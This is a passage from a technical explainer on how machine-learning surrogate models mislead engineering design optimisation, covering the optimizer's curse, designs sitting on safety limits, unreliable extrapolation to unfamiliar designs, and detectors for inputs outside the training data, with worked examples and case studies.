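where m is the average true value, τ the spread of true values and σ the spread of the errors. For the prediction of 122.9, it gives 100 + 22.9 × ½ = 111.5, which is right on average. If σ is the same for every design, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the team builds the same design with a more realistic expectation of it. The correction also requires σ, and a held-out test supplies σ only for designs like the training data.

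That gap is serious because the curse favours designs with large errors. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 equal designs are familiar, with prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and the other 100 are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 10. The highest prediction would be about 106 among the familiar designs and about 125 among the unfamiliar ones, so the chosen design would almost always be unfamiliar. A held-out test on familiar designs would show a typical error of 2, but the prediction for the chosen design would be about 25 too high. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated wing design, describes its own surrogate as having the largest error variance away from the training wings, which is where optimisation pushes designs.

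### When a design sits on a safety limit

Engineers usually minimise weight or cost subject to a limit on stress or temperature, and rarely maximise strength. The lightest or cheapest design that satisfies the limit is generally right at it, which makes the limit an "active" constraint. For example, if a bracket's predicted stress is below the limit, the optimiser removes material until the two are equal.

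Suppose a tension member has an allowable stress of 200 MPa and the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 5%. A member with a predicted stress of 150 MPa is almost certainly safe, because the prediction would have to be 25% too low for the true stress to reach 200 MPa. But the optimiser thins the member until the predicted stress reaches 200 MPa. Any underestimate then puts the true stress over the limit, so if errors are symmetric about zero, about half of such designs would be too weak. A more accurate surrogate would reduce how far these designs exceed the limit, but about half would still exceed it.

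Choosing the lightest of several designs makes the underestimate worse. Suppose the team tries 10 layouts that really need the same amount of steel, thins each until its predicted stress is 200 MPa, and keeps the lightest. Stress in a tension member is force divided by area, so the lightest layout is the one whose stress the surrogate underestimates most. It is safe only if none of the 10 errors is an underestimate, and the probability of that is (½)¹⁰, or 0.1%. The largest of the 10 underestimates is 7.7% on average, which makes the true stress about 200 / 0.923 = 217 MPa. With 1,000 layouts it would be about 239 MPa.

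A safety margin helps, but a margin large enough for a single design chosen without a search is too small for the design a search selects. Designing to a predicted 183.5 MPa leaves a 5% chance that a single layout exceeds 200 MPa, and the chance is higher for a layout selected by a search.

| Layouts compared | Chance that the lightest exceeds 200 MPa, designed to 200 | Designed to 183.5 |
|---|---|---|
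| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% |

To bring the risk back to 5% with 10 layouts, the team would have to design to about 174 MPa. These figures assume independent errors and equally good layouts, so they exaggerate the effect for most real searches. In general, though, the margin still has to grow with the number of candidates, and an optimiser may evaluate thousands.

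A surrogate can also miss a failure mode entirely, as the column model described earlier missed elastic buckling. *WingBench* points out that a search favours designs that fail this way because their score includes no penalty for the failure.

### How a search moves the inputs

So far the candidates were a fixed list. Most optimisers generate new ones as they go. A common method is gradient ascent, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, write as

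x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇f̂(x_t)

Here x_t is the design after t steps, f̂ is the surrogate, ∇f̂ is the direction in which its prediction rises fastest, and η sets the length of the step. The gradient of the surrogate is the gradient of the true function f plus the gradient of the error:

∇f̂ = ∇f + ∇(f̂ − f)

Training keeps the error term small near the data, but nothing keeps it small further away. Near a true optimum inside the search space, the gradient of the true objective, ∇f, is close to zero, so the error term largely determines the search direction.

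Suppose a design has one variable, x, and its true performance is 100 − (x − 5)², which peaks at x = 5. The training data cover x from 0 to 4. If a ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line with the correct slope at x = 4, which is 2, it predicts 99 + 2(x − 4) for x above 4. Gradient ascent with a step size of η = 0.5 then increases x by 1 at every step, even past the true peak.

| Steps from x = 4 | x | Prediction | True performance |
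|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 5 | 101 | 100 |
| 2 | 6 | 103 | 99 |
| 5 | 9 | 109 | 84 |
| 10 | 14 | 119 | 19 |

The network fits its training data perfectly, and no random error is involved here. The first step improves the design, but after that the prediction keeps rising while the design gets worse, and only a limit on x or on the number of steps would end the climb. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking, after "reward hacking", the term for a learning system that scores well by exploiting flaws in its scoring rule. With a Gaussian process instead of the network, the same climb would stop somewhere past the edge of the data, because the model's prediction eventually falls back towards the training average.

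In searches that use a population of candidates, one over-rated design can pull the others in the wrong direction. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) tested this by removing the influence of the best design found so far, whose score might be wrong, and the optimisation became significantly more robust. The surrogate was worse at finding designs that block a band of frequencies than designs that pass one. The paper suggests that designs that pass a band were more common in the design space, so the search could find them without leaving the training data.

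The resulting covariate shift is unusual because the new designs depend on the training data. The optimiser chooses them using a surrogate fitted to that data, so they come from a distribution q_D that depends on the training set D, rather than from a fixed distribution q. This is called feedback covariate shift. By contrast, a team that moves from notchbacks to estate cars knows what an estate car looks like before it trains a model.

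Suppose two teams use the same solver and design limits but train their models on different random samples of 500 simulations. The models would have errors in different places, so the optimisers would propose different designs. Neither team could assemble a representative test set in advance, because the proposed designs depend on the fitted model. The usual correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new cases, so it also needs those cases before the model is fitted. Prediction intervals need their own adjustment because the new cases depend on the model.

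### Evidence from engineering problems

Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, optimised a power module, which switches large currents in electric vehicles. The design variables were three layer thicknesses and the choice of ceramic, and the goals were low warpage, low stress in the brittle ceramic and low strain in the solder. Yeh ran 60 finite element simulations of about 2.9 hours each and trained surrogate models on 48 of them. Each search then made 20,000 surrogate evaluations, and Yeh re-simulated 13 of the winning designs.

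Warpage was within 1.1% of the prediction for every design. The stress surrogate was much less accurate from the start, and its errors were in the unsafe direction: it underestimated stress by 13 to 17% at the best-balanced designs of the two leading optimisers, and by 26% at their designs with the lowest predicted stress. For those lowest-stress designs, the surrogate predicted about 9.6 MPa, lower than anything in the database. The solver gave 13.0 MPa, higher than the 10.55 MPa of a design that Yeh had simulated before the search began.

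All these designs lay within the original thickness limits, so a range check would have passed them. But between 69 and 82% of the designs from these two optimisers had at least one thickness within 1% of a limit, where the data were sparsest. Adding the re-simulated designs to the training set and searching again cut the error at the lowest-stress designs to about 10%, and a further round barely changed it. Yeh calls the stress results indicative because a finer mesh changed the computed stress by up to 16% in either direction. The mesh could therefore explain the remaining 10% error, but it is a less likely explanation for the original 26%, which had the same sign at both designs.

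Optimising a design for several goals usually produces a Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another. *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of engineering design problems with their simulators, includes an electrical power converter with 5 switches, 4 diodes, 3 inductors and 6 capacitors. Felten, Apaza and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the converter's voltage gain and another to predict its ripple, the unwanted fluctuation in its output. They tuned both carefully, averaged over ensembles to reduce random error, and searched for the Pareto front with a genetic algorithm.

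Felten and colleagues repeated the experiment 10 times and re-evaluated the designs in the circuit simulator. In all 10 runs, the surrogates' predicted front diverged sharply from the simulated one, and a statistical test led them to reject the hypothesis that the two sets of points came from the same distribution. The test doesn't measure how much performance the designs lost. They blame mainly the ripple, which has extreme outliers and is hard to learn even on a logarithmic scale, while the gain is smoother. So part of the failure may be a poor fit within the data rather than extrapolation. They also note that similar surrogates had matched the simulated fronts in earlier work on turbomachinery.

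Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call the same gap an "optimization illusion". They design inductors and transformers for millimetre-wave chips, which work at the very high radio frequencies used by 5G and car radar. They define the illusion as a case where the surrogate has good held-out accuracy and the search ends with a predicted mismatch to the target of almost zero, but the mismatch is large when the design is simulated with an electromagnetic solver. They expect this when a search leaves the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is shifted just enough to miss the target.

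Their method first improves the data by choosing half of its 5,000 simulated inductors and 10,000 transformers at random and the other half to fill gaps in the range of performance. One network compresses an inductor's electrical response into six numbers, and the method searches over these numbers. A second network maps the result back to a geometry, and the search penalises geometries that break manufacturing rules or to which the second network assigns a low probability. When the team re-simulated the geometries, the typical error was 2.7%, against 12.9% for an ordinary network in the same role. In one example, the method took about two minutes to design an inductor with a quality factor of 27.5 (higher means less energy lost). Three other methods took between 0.8 and 29 hours and reached 24.9 to 27.7.

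Song and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the method eliminates the illusion. They report no count of illusory designs and no comparison with the safeguards switched off, and the 2.7% measures the second network rather than the gap between predicted and real performance at the end of a search.

### Changing the surrogate or restricting the search

Offline optimisation cannot run new simulations to check whether a design is as good as the model predicts, so its methods often avoid regions of high uncertainty, as Kim and colleagues note. Methods that can run new simulations deliberately sample those regions.

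Conservative objective models, a 2021 method by Trabucco and colleagues, train the surrogate to give low scores to the designs a search would find. Training repeats two steps:

1. Start from designs in the dataset and take a few steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate. Call the resulting designs x′.
2. Adjust the surrogate to reduce the loss below.

loss = mean of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data + α · [mean of f̂(x′) − mean of f̂(x) over the data]

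The first term of the training loss fits the surrogate to the known results. The second term increases when the surrogate scores the new designs above the known ones, so training lowers the new designs' scores. When a search then starts from a good known design, the surrogate predicts less improvement from moving away from the data.

The constant α sets how strongly training lowers the predicted scores. If α is too small, the search still moves far outside the data, and if it is too large, the search hardly moves. The team can't tell which has happened without new simulations. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness. The first few steps of a search reach only a small part of the region outside the data, and a longer or different search may go elsewhere. The lowered scores are also not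 guaranteed bounds. For a quantity with an upper limit, such as stress, the sign of the second term has to change because a low prediction is the unsafe one.

Dao and colleagues limit how much the surrogate's average prediction can change when its parameters change slightly. This constraint doesn't depend on choosing particular designs. They approximate this "sharpness" by multiplying the size of the parameter change by the length of the average prediction's gradient with respect to the parameters. Adding the constraint to existing methods improved results by up to 9.6%. Its justification relies on the assumption that some small change in the parameters would turn the surrogate into the true function, which is hard to defend if the physics changes outside the data.

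A trust region restricts the search instead. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. Draw a small region around the best design that the solver has confirmed.
2. Find the best predicted design within it.
3. Run the solver and divide the actual improvement by the predicted one.
4. Enlarge the region if the ratio is close to 1, and shrink it if the ratio is small or negative. Then refit and repeat.

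In the one-variable example, a region of radius 1 around x = 4 leads to x = 5. The predicted gain is 2 and the real gain is 1, so the ratio is 0.5. If the team took another step of 1 without refitting, the predicted gain would again be 2, but performance would fall by 1, and the rule would reject the step. The method is reliable because its third step compares the predicted gain with the real one. Offline optimisation lacks this comparison, so the radius is a guess. The optimiser also still favours designs that the model overestimates inside the region, and a small region can keep the search near a mediocre design when a much better one exists further away.

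A penalty for leaving the data replaces the hard boundary with a gradual cost:

score = prediction − λ · (distance from the training data)²

The distance can be geometric, or it can come from a detector of unfamiliar designs. In the example, the score is 99 + 2d − λd², where d = x − 4, and it is highest at d = 1/λ. With λ = 1, the search stops at x = 5, the true optimum. With λ = 0.1, it continues to x = 14, where the true performance is 19, and with λ = 10, it stops at x = 4.1 and gains almost nothing. Identifying the right λ would require knowing the true curve.

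Song and colleagues use a penalty of this kind in the last stage of their circuit designs, based on the squared distance from the layout that the networks produced. The penalty keeps the layout sensible, while a simulator protects against surrogate error by evaluating every candidate in that stage.

*WingBench* applies a stricter rule to the final choice. Its baseline methods always return the best design that an evaluation has already shown to work. An untested design would be the better choice only if its probability of working, multiplied by its expected performance if it works, exceeded the proven design's performance. If the proven design scores 100 and the untested one has a predicted score of 116 and an 80% chance of working, the product is about 93, which is below 100. The predicted score of 116 is also likely to be too high, because the search selected the design for its high prediction.

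### Training to rank designs

A team choosing a design only needs the surrogate to rank the best one first. Suppose three designs have true values of 90, 95 and 96, where higher is better. A surrogate that predicts 70, 75 and 76 is off by 20 each time but still ranks the best design first. If a second surrogate predicts 90, 96 and 95, its errors are at most 1, but the team using it would choose the wrong design. Squared error, the usual training loss, is lower for the second surrogate.

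Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train on pairs of designs instead. They label the top fifth of the dataset as near-optimal and mostly pair designs from this group with designs from the rest. For a better design a and a worse design b, the loss is

max(0, 0.4 − (f̂(a) − f̂(b)))

which is zero once the better design scores at least 0.4 higher. A tenth of the pairs lie within the top group, so that the surrogate also learns an order among good designs.

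They support the method with a bound on the probability that a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. In simplified notation:

ranking error ≤ training ranking error + C + L · (W_top + W_rest)

C accounts for the model's flexibility and the limited number of samples. W_top is the average distance the better designs in the training pairs would have to move to become the truly near-optimal designs, and W_rest is the corresponding distance for the other designs. L limits how quickly the loss can change with distance. This bound has a similar structure to the earlier one for car surrogates. Simulating more ordinary designs reduces C but doesn't change W_top, which Lyu and colleagues identify as the dominant source of error.

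They also derive a bound for surrogates trained on squared error. It contains the factor 8/γ², where γ is the smallest true difference between a near-optimal design and a worse one, so it becomes very loose when good designs have similar true values. They argue from this that ranking is provably better if γ is small, the surrogate ranks its training pairs well and the shift is moderate. But both bounds are upper limits, and a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. The squared-error bound as stated also has no term for distribution shift, so the two bounds aren't directly comparable.

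The experiments are more persuasive. On a standard test function with three peaks, Lyu and colleagues trained on only the worst 60% of the sampled designs. The surrogate trained with squared error made the landscape too flat and missed one peak, while the surrogate trained to rank designs recovered all three. Across five tasks from Design-Bench, a common test suite for offline optimisation, their method had an average rank of 1.6 among the seven methods in the main comparison. In the task of shaping a four-legged robot for speed, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the best design in the dataset.

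Those scores are inflated for every method in the comparison, because each method proposes 128 designs and the benchmark counts only the one with the best true performance. A team that can build only one design would have to know which of the 128 to choose. A ranking surrogate also doesn't predict values in physical units. It can order brackets by stress, but on its own it can't show whether any of them is below 200 MPa. A design with an active safety constraint still needs a second model, or a solver, for that constraint.

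In the same experiments, all three surrogates that Lyu and colleagues compared made larger ranking errors farther from the data. They conclude that if the near-optimal designs lie far enough from the data, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions. Their bound can't prove this, because the error can be small even when its upper limit is large. But the conclusion follows from the earlier point that many functions fit the same data. If two of them have their optimum in different places outside the data, no method can use the data to determine which one is true.

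A team can sometimes reduce the mismatch before training. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*, Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour (2026) optimised the pressure in an oil well over about 20 time steps. Dropping the pressure quickly raises early production but squeezes the rock and closes the fractures that the oil flows through. They used few simulations, typically 50 to 150. They first trained on noisy, randomly varied pressure schedules, then replaced these with smooth declines, constant stretches and combinations of the two, which look more like the schedules an optimiser passes through. Searches with the new surrogate agreed with the full simulator to within a few percent of total production. Most of the remaining failures involved schedules near the edge of the training data, or searches that stopped at a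 local optimum. The approach depends on knowing roughly what a good solution looks like, and this team had already optimised a similar reservoir with the full simulator.

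## How large are the errors on unfamiliar designs?

Measured errors on unfamiliar designs range from slightly above those on familiar designs to larger than the error from predicting zero everywhere. Errors increase least when only the shape changes and the training data contain similar shapes, and most when the new cases also come from a different solver at a different air speed. The most detailed evidence is for cars, because several groups have published large sets of simulated cars that others can use to test their surrogates.

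### What an error of 1 means

The car studies mainly predict the pressure at each point on a car's surface. They report the relative L2 error:

relative L2 error = √( Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σpᵢ² )

Here pᵢ is the solver's pressure at point i and p̂ᵢ is the surrogate's prediction. Nerrise and colleagues calculate this error over each car's entire surface and then average it over the test cars. If a surrogate predicts zero everywhere, the two sums are equal and the error is 1. The solvers give pressure relative to the undisturbed air, so predicting zero everywhere means assuming that the car does not disturb the air. The error can exceed 1, since predictions of the right size but with the wrong sign everywhere would give an error of 2.

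A stricter baseline predicts each car's true average pressure at every point on its surface. Its error on DrivAerNet++ is 0.77. A real surrogate would not have the true average, but the baseline contains no information about where the pressure is high or low. Nerrise and colleagues therefore treat any model with a higher error as having learned no pattern beyond the average. That is slightly too harsh, since a prediction with exactly the right pattern but values 1.8 times too large would have an error of 0.8.

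### New body types, same solver

*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven model configurations on DrivAerNet++, a set of 8,150 simulations of notchbacks, estates and fastbacks (whose roofs slope down to the tail). All the simulations use the same solver and air speed, so a new body type is purely a covariate shift. On 1,154 held-out cars of the same three types, errors ranged from 0.14 for the strongest model to 0.38 for the weakest.

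They then withheld entire body types from two of the better models, the transformer networks Transolver and Transolver++. On the ordinary held-out test, these models had errors of 0.150 and 0.157.

| Trained on | Training cars | Tested on | Transolver | Transolver++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estates and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estates | 0.239 | 0.218 |
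| Fastbacks | 4,265 | Estates and notchbacks | 0.254 | 0.245 |
| Estates | 1,108 | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 0.398 | 0.419 |
| Notchbacks | 1,122 | Estates and fastbacks | 0.430 | 0.448 |
| Estates and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 0.489 | 0.499 |

Both models were almost as accurate on unseen notchbacks as on familiar cars, but their errors on unseen fastbacks were more than three times as high as on the ordinary test. The fastback errors were still well below the 0.77 error from predicting a constant, so the predictions contained useful information about the pressure pattern.

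Fastbacks make up about two thirds of the dataset, so withholding them also removes most of the training data. Elrefaie and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the errors come from the unfamiliar shape or the smaller training set. They suggest comparing training sets of equal size to separate the two effects.

The table does suggest that training-set size is not the whole explanation. When Transolver trained only on estates, 79% of its test cars were fastbacks and the rest were notchbacks. Its average error was about 0.40, so its error on the fastbacks was at most 0.46, even if it predicted the notchbacks as well as familiar cars, with an error of 0.15 (0.79 × 0.46 + 0.21 × 0.15 ≈ 0.40). Adding a thousand notchbacks doubled the training set, but the error on fastbacks was then 0.49. The extra cars apparently did not help, although the difference is small enough that another training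 run might reverse it.

The scoring procedure can affect the measured error as much as the shift does. These networks predict 10,000 surface points at a time, but the solver's surface mesh has about 455,000. On a sample of 61 cars, Transolver's error was 0.144 at the predicted points. When Elrefaie and colleagues filled in the rest of the mesh by interpolating between those points, the error rose to 0.271, a larger increase than withholding estates caused. When they instead ran the network repeatedly until it had predicted every point, the error was 0.148.

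### New shapes and new physics together

Nerrise and colleagues applied five surrogates trained on 436 notchbacks from DrivAerML to four other datasets without adapting them. One was DrivAerNet++, and the others contained quarter-scale SUVs and two kinds of simplified test body, the Ahmed and Windsor bodies. All four datasets differ from DrivAerML in shape, turbulence model and air speed, so the inputs and the physics change together.

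| Surrogate | DrivAerML (own data) | DrivAerNet++ | SUVs | Ahmed bodies | Windsor bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTransolver | 0.037 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Transolver | 0.042 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| DoMINO | 0.186 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| GINO | 0.268 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.278 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Constant pressure | | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

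GeoTransolver's error on DrivAerNet++ was 1.271, which is 34 times its error on its own data, DrivAerML, and worse than predicting zero. Of the 20 errors on new datasets, nine exceed 1 and 16 exceed the error from predicting the constant. Accuracy on DrivAerML did not reliably predict accuracy on other datasets. GeoTransolver was the most accurate of the five models on DrivAerML and on the Windsor bodies but the least accurate on DrivAerNet++.

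The bound described earlier, L · D + δ, splits such a gap into a part due to the distance between the shapes (D) and a part due to changed physics (δ). By the paper's measure of distance, the DrivAerNet++ cars lie a median of 0.020 body lengths from the nearest training car, only slightly farther than held-out cars from DrivAerML, at 0.018. This would suggest that nearly all of the gap comes from changed physics.

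But the distance measure is too coarse to support that conclusion. It represents each car by 1,024 points on its surface. For points scattered at random, the typical gap to the nearest point in another sample is about ½√(A/1,024), where A is the surface area in squared body lengths. A box with the proportions of a car, 0.4 body lengths wide and 0.3 high, has an area of 1.64, which gives a gap of 0.020. The distance between two samples from the *same* car would therefore be about as large as the measured distances, so those distances can't show how different the shapes are.

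Comparing the two car studies gives better evidence that the physics matters. In both, a Transolver trained only on notchbacks was tested on other DrivAerNet++ cars. The error was 0.43 when the training notchbacks came from DrivAerNet++ and 1.02 when they came from DrivAerML. The comparison is imperfect because the first model trained on 1,122 cars and the second on 436, and their test sets differed. Still, unfamiliar body types alone seem unlikely to explain an error of 1.02.

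Air speed could account for a good part of the error. Pressure around a car grows roughly with the square of the speed, so pressures on the same car are (38.9/30)² = 1.68 times as high at DrivAerML's speed as at DrivAerNet++'s. A surrogate that predicted the DrivAerML pressures perfectly but did not take speed as an input would therefore have a relative error of 0.68 on the same cars at the lower speed. Dividing its predictions by 1.68 would remove that error. Nerrise and colleagues do not isolate the effect of speed, so how much it contributes is unknown.

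Some of the shift on the Windsor bodies comes from how the dataset orients them, not from their aerodynamics. The dataset uses the y axis for height, and Nerrise and colleagues left the axes and body sizes as published, so the surrogates received bodies turned on their sides. This probably inflated the errors. An engineer could easily make the same mistake when importing a design from another program.

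The pressure error was also a poor guide to the error in drag. GeoTransolver's drag predictions were off by 0.8% on its own data, 50% on DrivAerNet++ and 199% on the SUVs, although its pressure error was lower on the SUVs than on DrivAerNet++. Drag depends on the sum of forces over the surface, so pressure errors can cancel or add up depending on where they occur. Lift errors were even larger. On the Windsor bodies, two surrogates had average errors of more than 120 times the true lift, probably because some bodies have almost no lift, which makes even small errors enormous in relative terms. But even on DrivAerML, the best surrogate's lift error was 26%.

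### How much a few new simulations help

Fine-tuning GeoTransolver (continuing to train the existing model on new data) with ten DrivAerNet++ simulations reduced its pressure error from 1.271 to 0.205. Training the same network from scratch on the same ten simulations gave an error of 0.202, so pretraining gave no advantage in this test.

Nerrise and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch for all five surrogates on all four datasets, for both pressure and wall shear stress (the friction of the air along the surface). Fine-tuning had the lower error in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Within the Windsor-body dataset alone, fine-tuning gave Transolver a 40% lower pressure error than training from scratch, but GeoTransolver a 41% higher one.

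These results depend on the training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was 20 times smaller for the fine-tuned models than for the models trained from scratch. A small rate is sensible for preserving what a model has already learned, but it may also slow the model's shift away from the old solver's behaviour. A different rate might change the count of 17.

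The number of new simulations matters too. Nerrise and colleagues tested a sixth surrogate, AB-UPT, on the Ahmed bodies with several amounts of data:

| New simulations | Error after fine-tuning | Error from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| 40 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| 150 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

Pretraining helped when the team had almost no new data, hurt when it had a moderate amount, and made no difference when it had 150 simulations. Where pretraining helped, both errors were still too large for most design work.

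Fine-tuning also made the surrogates worse on the cars they were first trained on. Transolver's error on DrivAerML rose from 0.042 to 0.350 after it adapted to DrivAerNet++. To reduce this forgetting, Nerrise and colleagues developed GeoReplay, which keeps some of the old simulations in training. It favours those whose shapes resemble the new cars, and uses an old simulation's update only if it points in broadly the same direction as the update from the new data. With GeoReplay, Transolver's error on DrivAerML rose only to 0.096. The method lowered the error on the original data in 77 of 80 settings but left the error on the new data almost unchanged, so it reduces forgetting without making pretraining more useful for the new cars.

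Training on more varied data from the start didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, the team trained surrogates on several datasets together and tested them on one they had left out. The pressure errors were 6 to 20 times those of a surrogate trained on the left-out dataset. When the mixture included all five datasets, the errors were similar to those of surrogates trained on each one alone, and 12 to 13% lower on DrivAerML.

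### One variable beyond its limit

The car studies change dozens of dimensions at once, but Verrinder and Markham (2026) changed only one in *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*. Their surrogate predicts six properties of a quantum-well laser, which is a stack of thin semiconductor layers, from 12 variables that describe the layers. They simulated 4,999 designs and trained a small neural network on 3,499 of them. On held-out designs, the average error was 1.9% for the threshold current, at which the laser starts to emit a beam, and 1.7% for the internal loss, which measures how much light the layers absorb.

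They then took one good design and increased the thickness of its waveguide, the layers that confine the light, from 80 nm to 1,000 nm. The training designs stopped at 500 nm. The other variables stayed fixed and the same solver computed the true values, so this is another pure covariate shift. Beyond 500 nm, the predictions of threshold current and internal loss diverged from the simulation, and the predicted internal loss immediately changed in the wrong direction.

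An optimiser that followed this prediction would make the laser worse with every step. But the result comes from one variable in one design, and Verrinder and Markham show it only as a graph, without error figures. They expect the rate of divergence to depend on which variable leaves its range.

### Shapes between the training shapes

A new design does not always require extrapolation. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (Shukla, Redding and colleagues, 2026) studies 37 blunt-nosed shapes in air at 11 times the speed of sound. A single parameter sets the curvature behind the nose. The team split the shapes into two evenly spaced families. They then repeatedly withheld one shape, trained on the rest of its family and predicted the flow around the withheld shape.

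Each surrogate had only 16 or 19 training shapes, but the errors were small, at 1.2% for drag, 1.6% for average surface heating and 5.3% for peak heating. The solver and flight conditions did not change. With one shape parameter, every withheld shape except those at the ends of a family has a training shape on each side, so this was mostly a test of interpolation. The test shows that a surrogate can predict an unseen design from very little data if the design fills a small gap in a smooth family.

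Whether an error is small enough depends on how much the designs being compared differ. Shukla and colleagues used their surrogate to evaluate 1,001 shapes and found 200 that offered the best trade-offs between drag and heating. Across these 200, drag varied by 6.7% and peak heating by 4.4%. The drag error of 1.2% is small enough to distinguish many of the designs. The peak-heating error of 5.3% is larger than the whole range, so the surrogate can't reliably identify the design with the highest peak heating. The team therefore reported peak heating but did not use it as a design objective.

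### What average errors leave out

Peak heating was the hardest of the three quantities to predict, and it matters most directly for safety because it determines what the heat shield has to withstand. Shukla and colleagues explain that a small average error over the whole flow would not guarantee a good prediction of peak heating. In their three-dimensional simulations of another vehicle, only about one mesh point in 190 lies on the surface. If training gives every point equal weight, the surface points hardly affect the result, even though drag and heating depend entirely on conditions there.

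Surface heating also depends on how quickly the temperature changes with distance from the wall. Suppose a surrogate's temperature error is a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 K. If the wave repeats every 10 mm, the error in the gradient is at most 2π × 1/10, or about 0.6 K per mm. If it repeats every 0.1 mm, the gradient can be wrong by 63 K per mm. The second surrogate could therefore predict a very different amount of heat entering the wall, even though its temperature error is no larger. Near-wall errors also tend to have the same sign over much of the surface, so they add up instead of cancelling.

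For this reason, Shukla and colleagues trained a separate surrogate directly on the surface quantities of the three-dimensional vehicle. It predicted the total heat load to within 0.22%. Their surrogate for the full flow around the same vehicle had a 12% error in gas density at an angle it had not been trained on.

Averaging over designs can also hide large individual errors. Verrinder and Markham searched a million candidate lasers inside the training limits and simulated the 37 with the best predicted trade-offs. The average error in threshold current was 3.4%, but the largest was 26.5%. For internal loss, the mean absolute error was 3.19% and the mean signed error was −3.11%, so nearly all the sizable errors were underestimates. Lower loss is better, so the surrogate made almost all of the selected lasers look better than they were, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse. Neither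 relative L2 error nor mean absolute error would show this bias, because both ignore the sign of the errors.

None of these measures shows how often a surrogate wrongly predicts that a design meets a safety requirement. Counting those cases would require a stated limit, and the car studies don't set one. A pressure error of 0.17 might be harmless when comparing the drag of two cars but unacceptable when checking the load on a roof panel.

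In all four studies, the "true" values come from simulations. Verrinder and Markham have not yet compared their predictions with real lasers. Shukla and colleagues simulated a flat, two-dimensional cross-section of each nose shape, which changes the heating, and they warn against applying the absolute values to a three-dimensional vehicle. An engineer who did so would have the solver's error, which the withheld-shape tests can't measure, on top of the surrogate's 5.3%.

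## How can one tell that a design lies outside the data?

A surrogate's prediction does not show whether a design is unfamiliar. A separate calculation, called a detector, scores how unfamiliar a new design is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors compare the design's inputs with those of the training designs, while a few examine how the surrogate behaves near the new design. Scoring a design does not require running the solver, so a detector can check designs during a search.

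### Measuring distance from the training designs

A range check costs two comparisons per variable, but it ignores unusual combinations and gaps in the data.

A convex-hull test catches unusual combinations of variable values by checking whether some weighted average of the training designs equals the new one. The check is a linear programme with one unknown per training design, which standard software solves quickly for datasets of ordinary size without constructing the hull. The test still accepts designs in gaps inside the hull, and with many variables it flags almost every new design.

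The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a design x is from the average training design μ, taking into account how the variables vary together:

D = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) )

S is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised variables (average 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

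Suppose a bracket's length x₁ and width x₂ each run from −3 to 3 in the data, with a correlation of 0.95, so long brackets are nearly always wide. The long, wide bracket (2, 2) and the long, narrow bracket (2, −2) both pass a range check and are 2.8 from the average by ordinary distance.

| Bracket | x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂² | Divided by 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 − 7.6 + 4 = 0.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
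| (2, −2) | 4 + 7.6 + 4 = 15.6 | 160 | 12.6 |

If the data are normally distributed, the share of designs beyond a distance D is e^(−D²/2). About 13% of brackets are further out than the wide one, and almost none are further out than the narrow one.

Leverage, a measure from linear regression, gives the same information as D. It is h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where each row of X is a training design. If every variable has a mean of zero, h equals D² divided by N − 1, where N is the number of training designs. With 500 brackets, the wide one has a leverage of 0.008 and the narrow one 0.32. A common rule of thumb is to flag any design whose leverage is more than three times the training average, which makes the threshold 0.012 here. Both measures require inverting a matrix with one row and column per variable. With 500 cars and 30,000 coordinates, that matrix has no inverse, so the team has to reduce the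 number of variables first.

Both measures also assume that the data form a single cloud around one centre. Nearest-neighbour distance, the average distance to the k closest training designs, makes no such assumption, but it requires comparing each new design with the whole dataset. With k = 1, a design close to one stray training point looks as familiar as a design close to fifty, a weakness that Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*. Kernel density estimation deals with this by placing a small bump on every training design and adding the bumps up:

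density at x = (1/N) Σ K_b(x − xᵢ)

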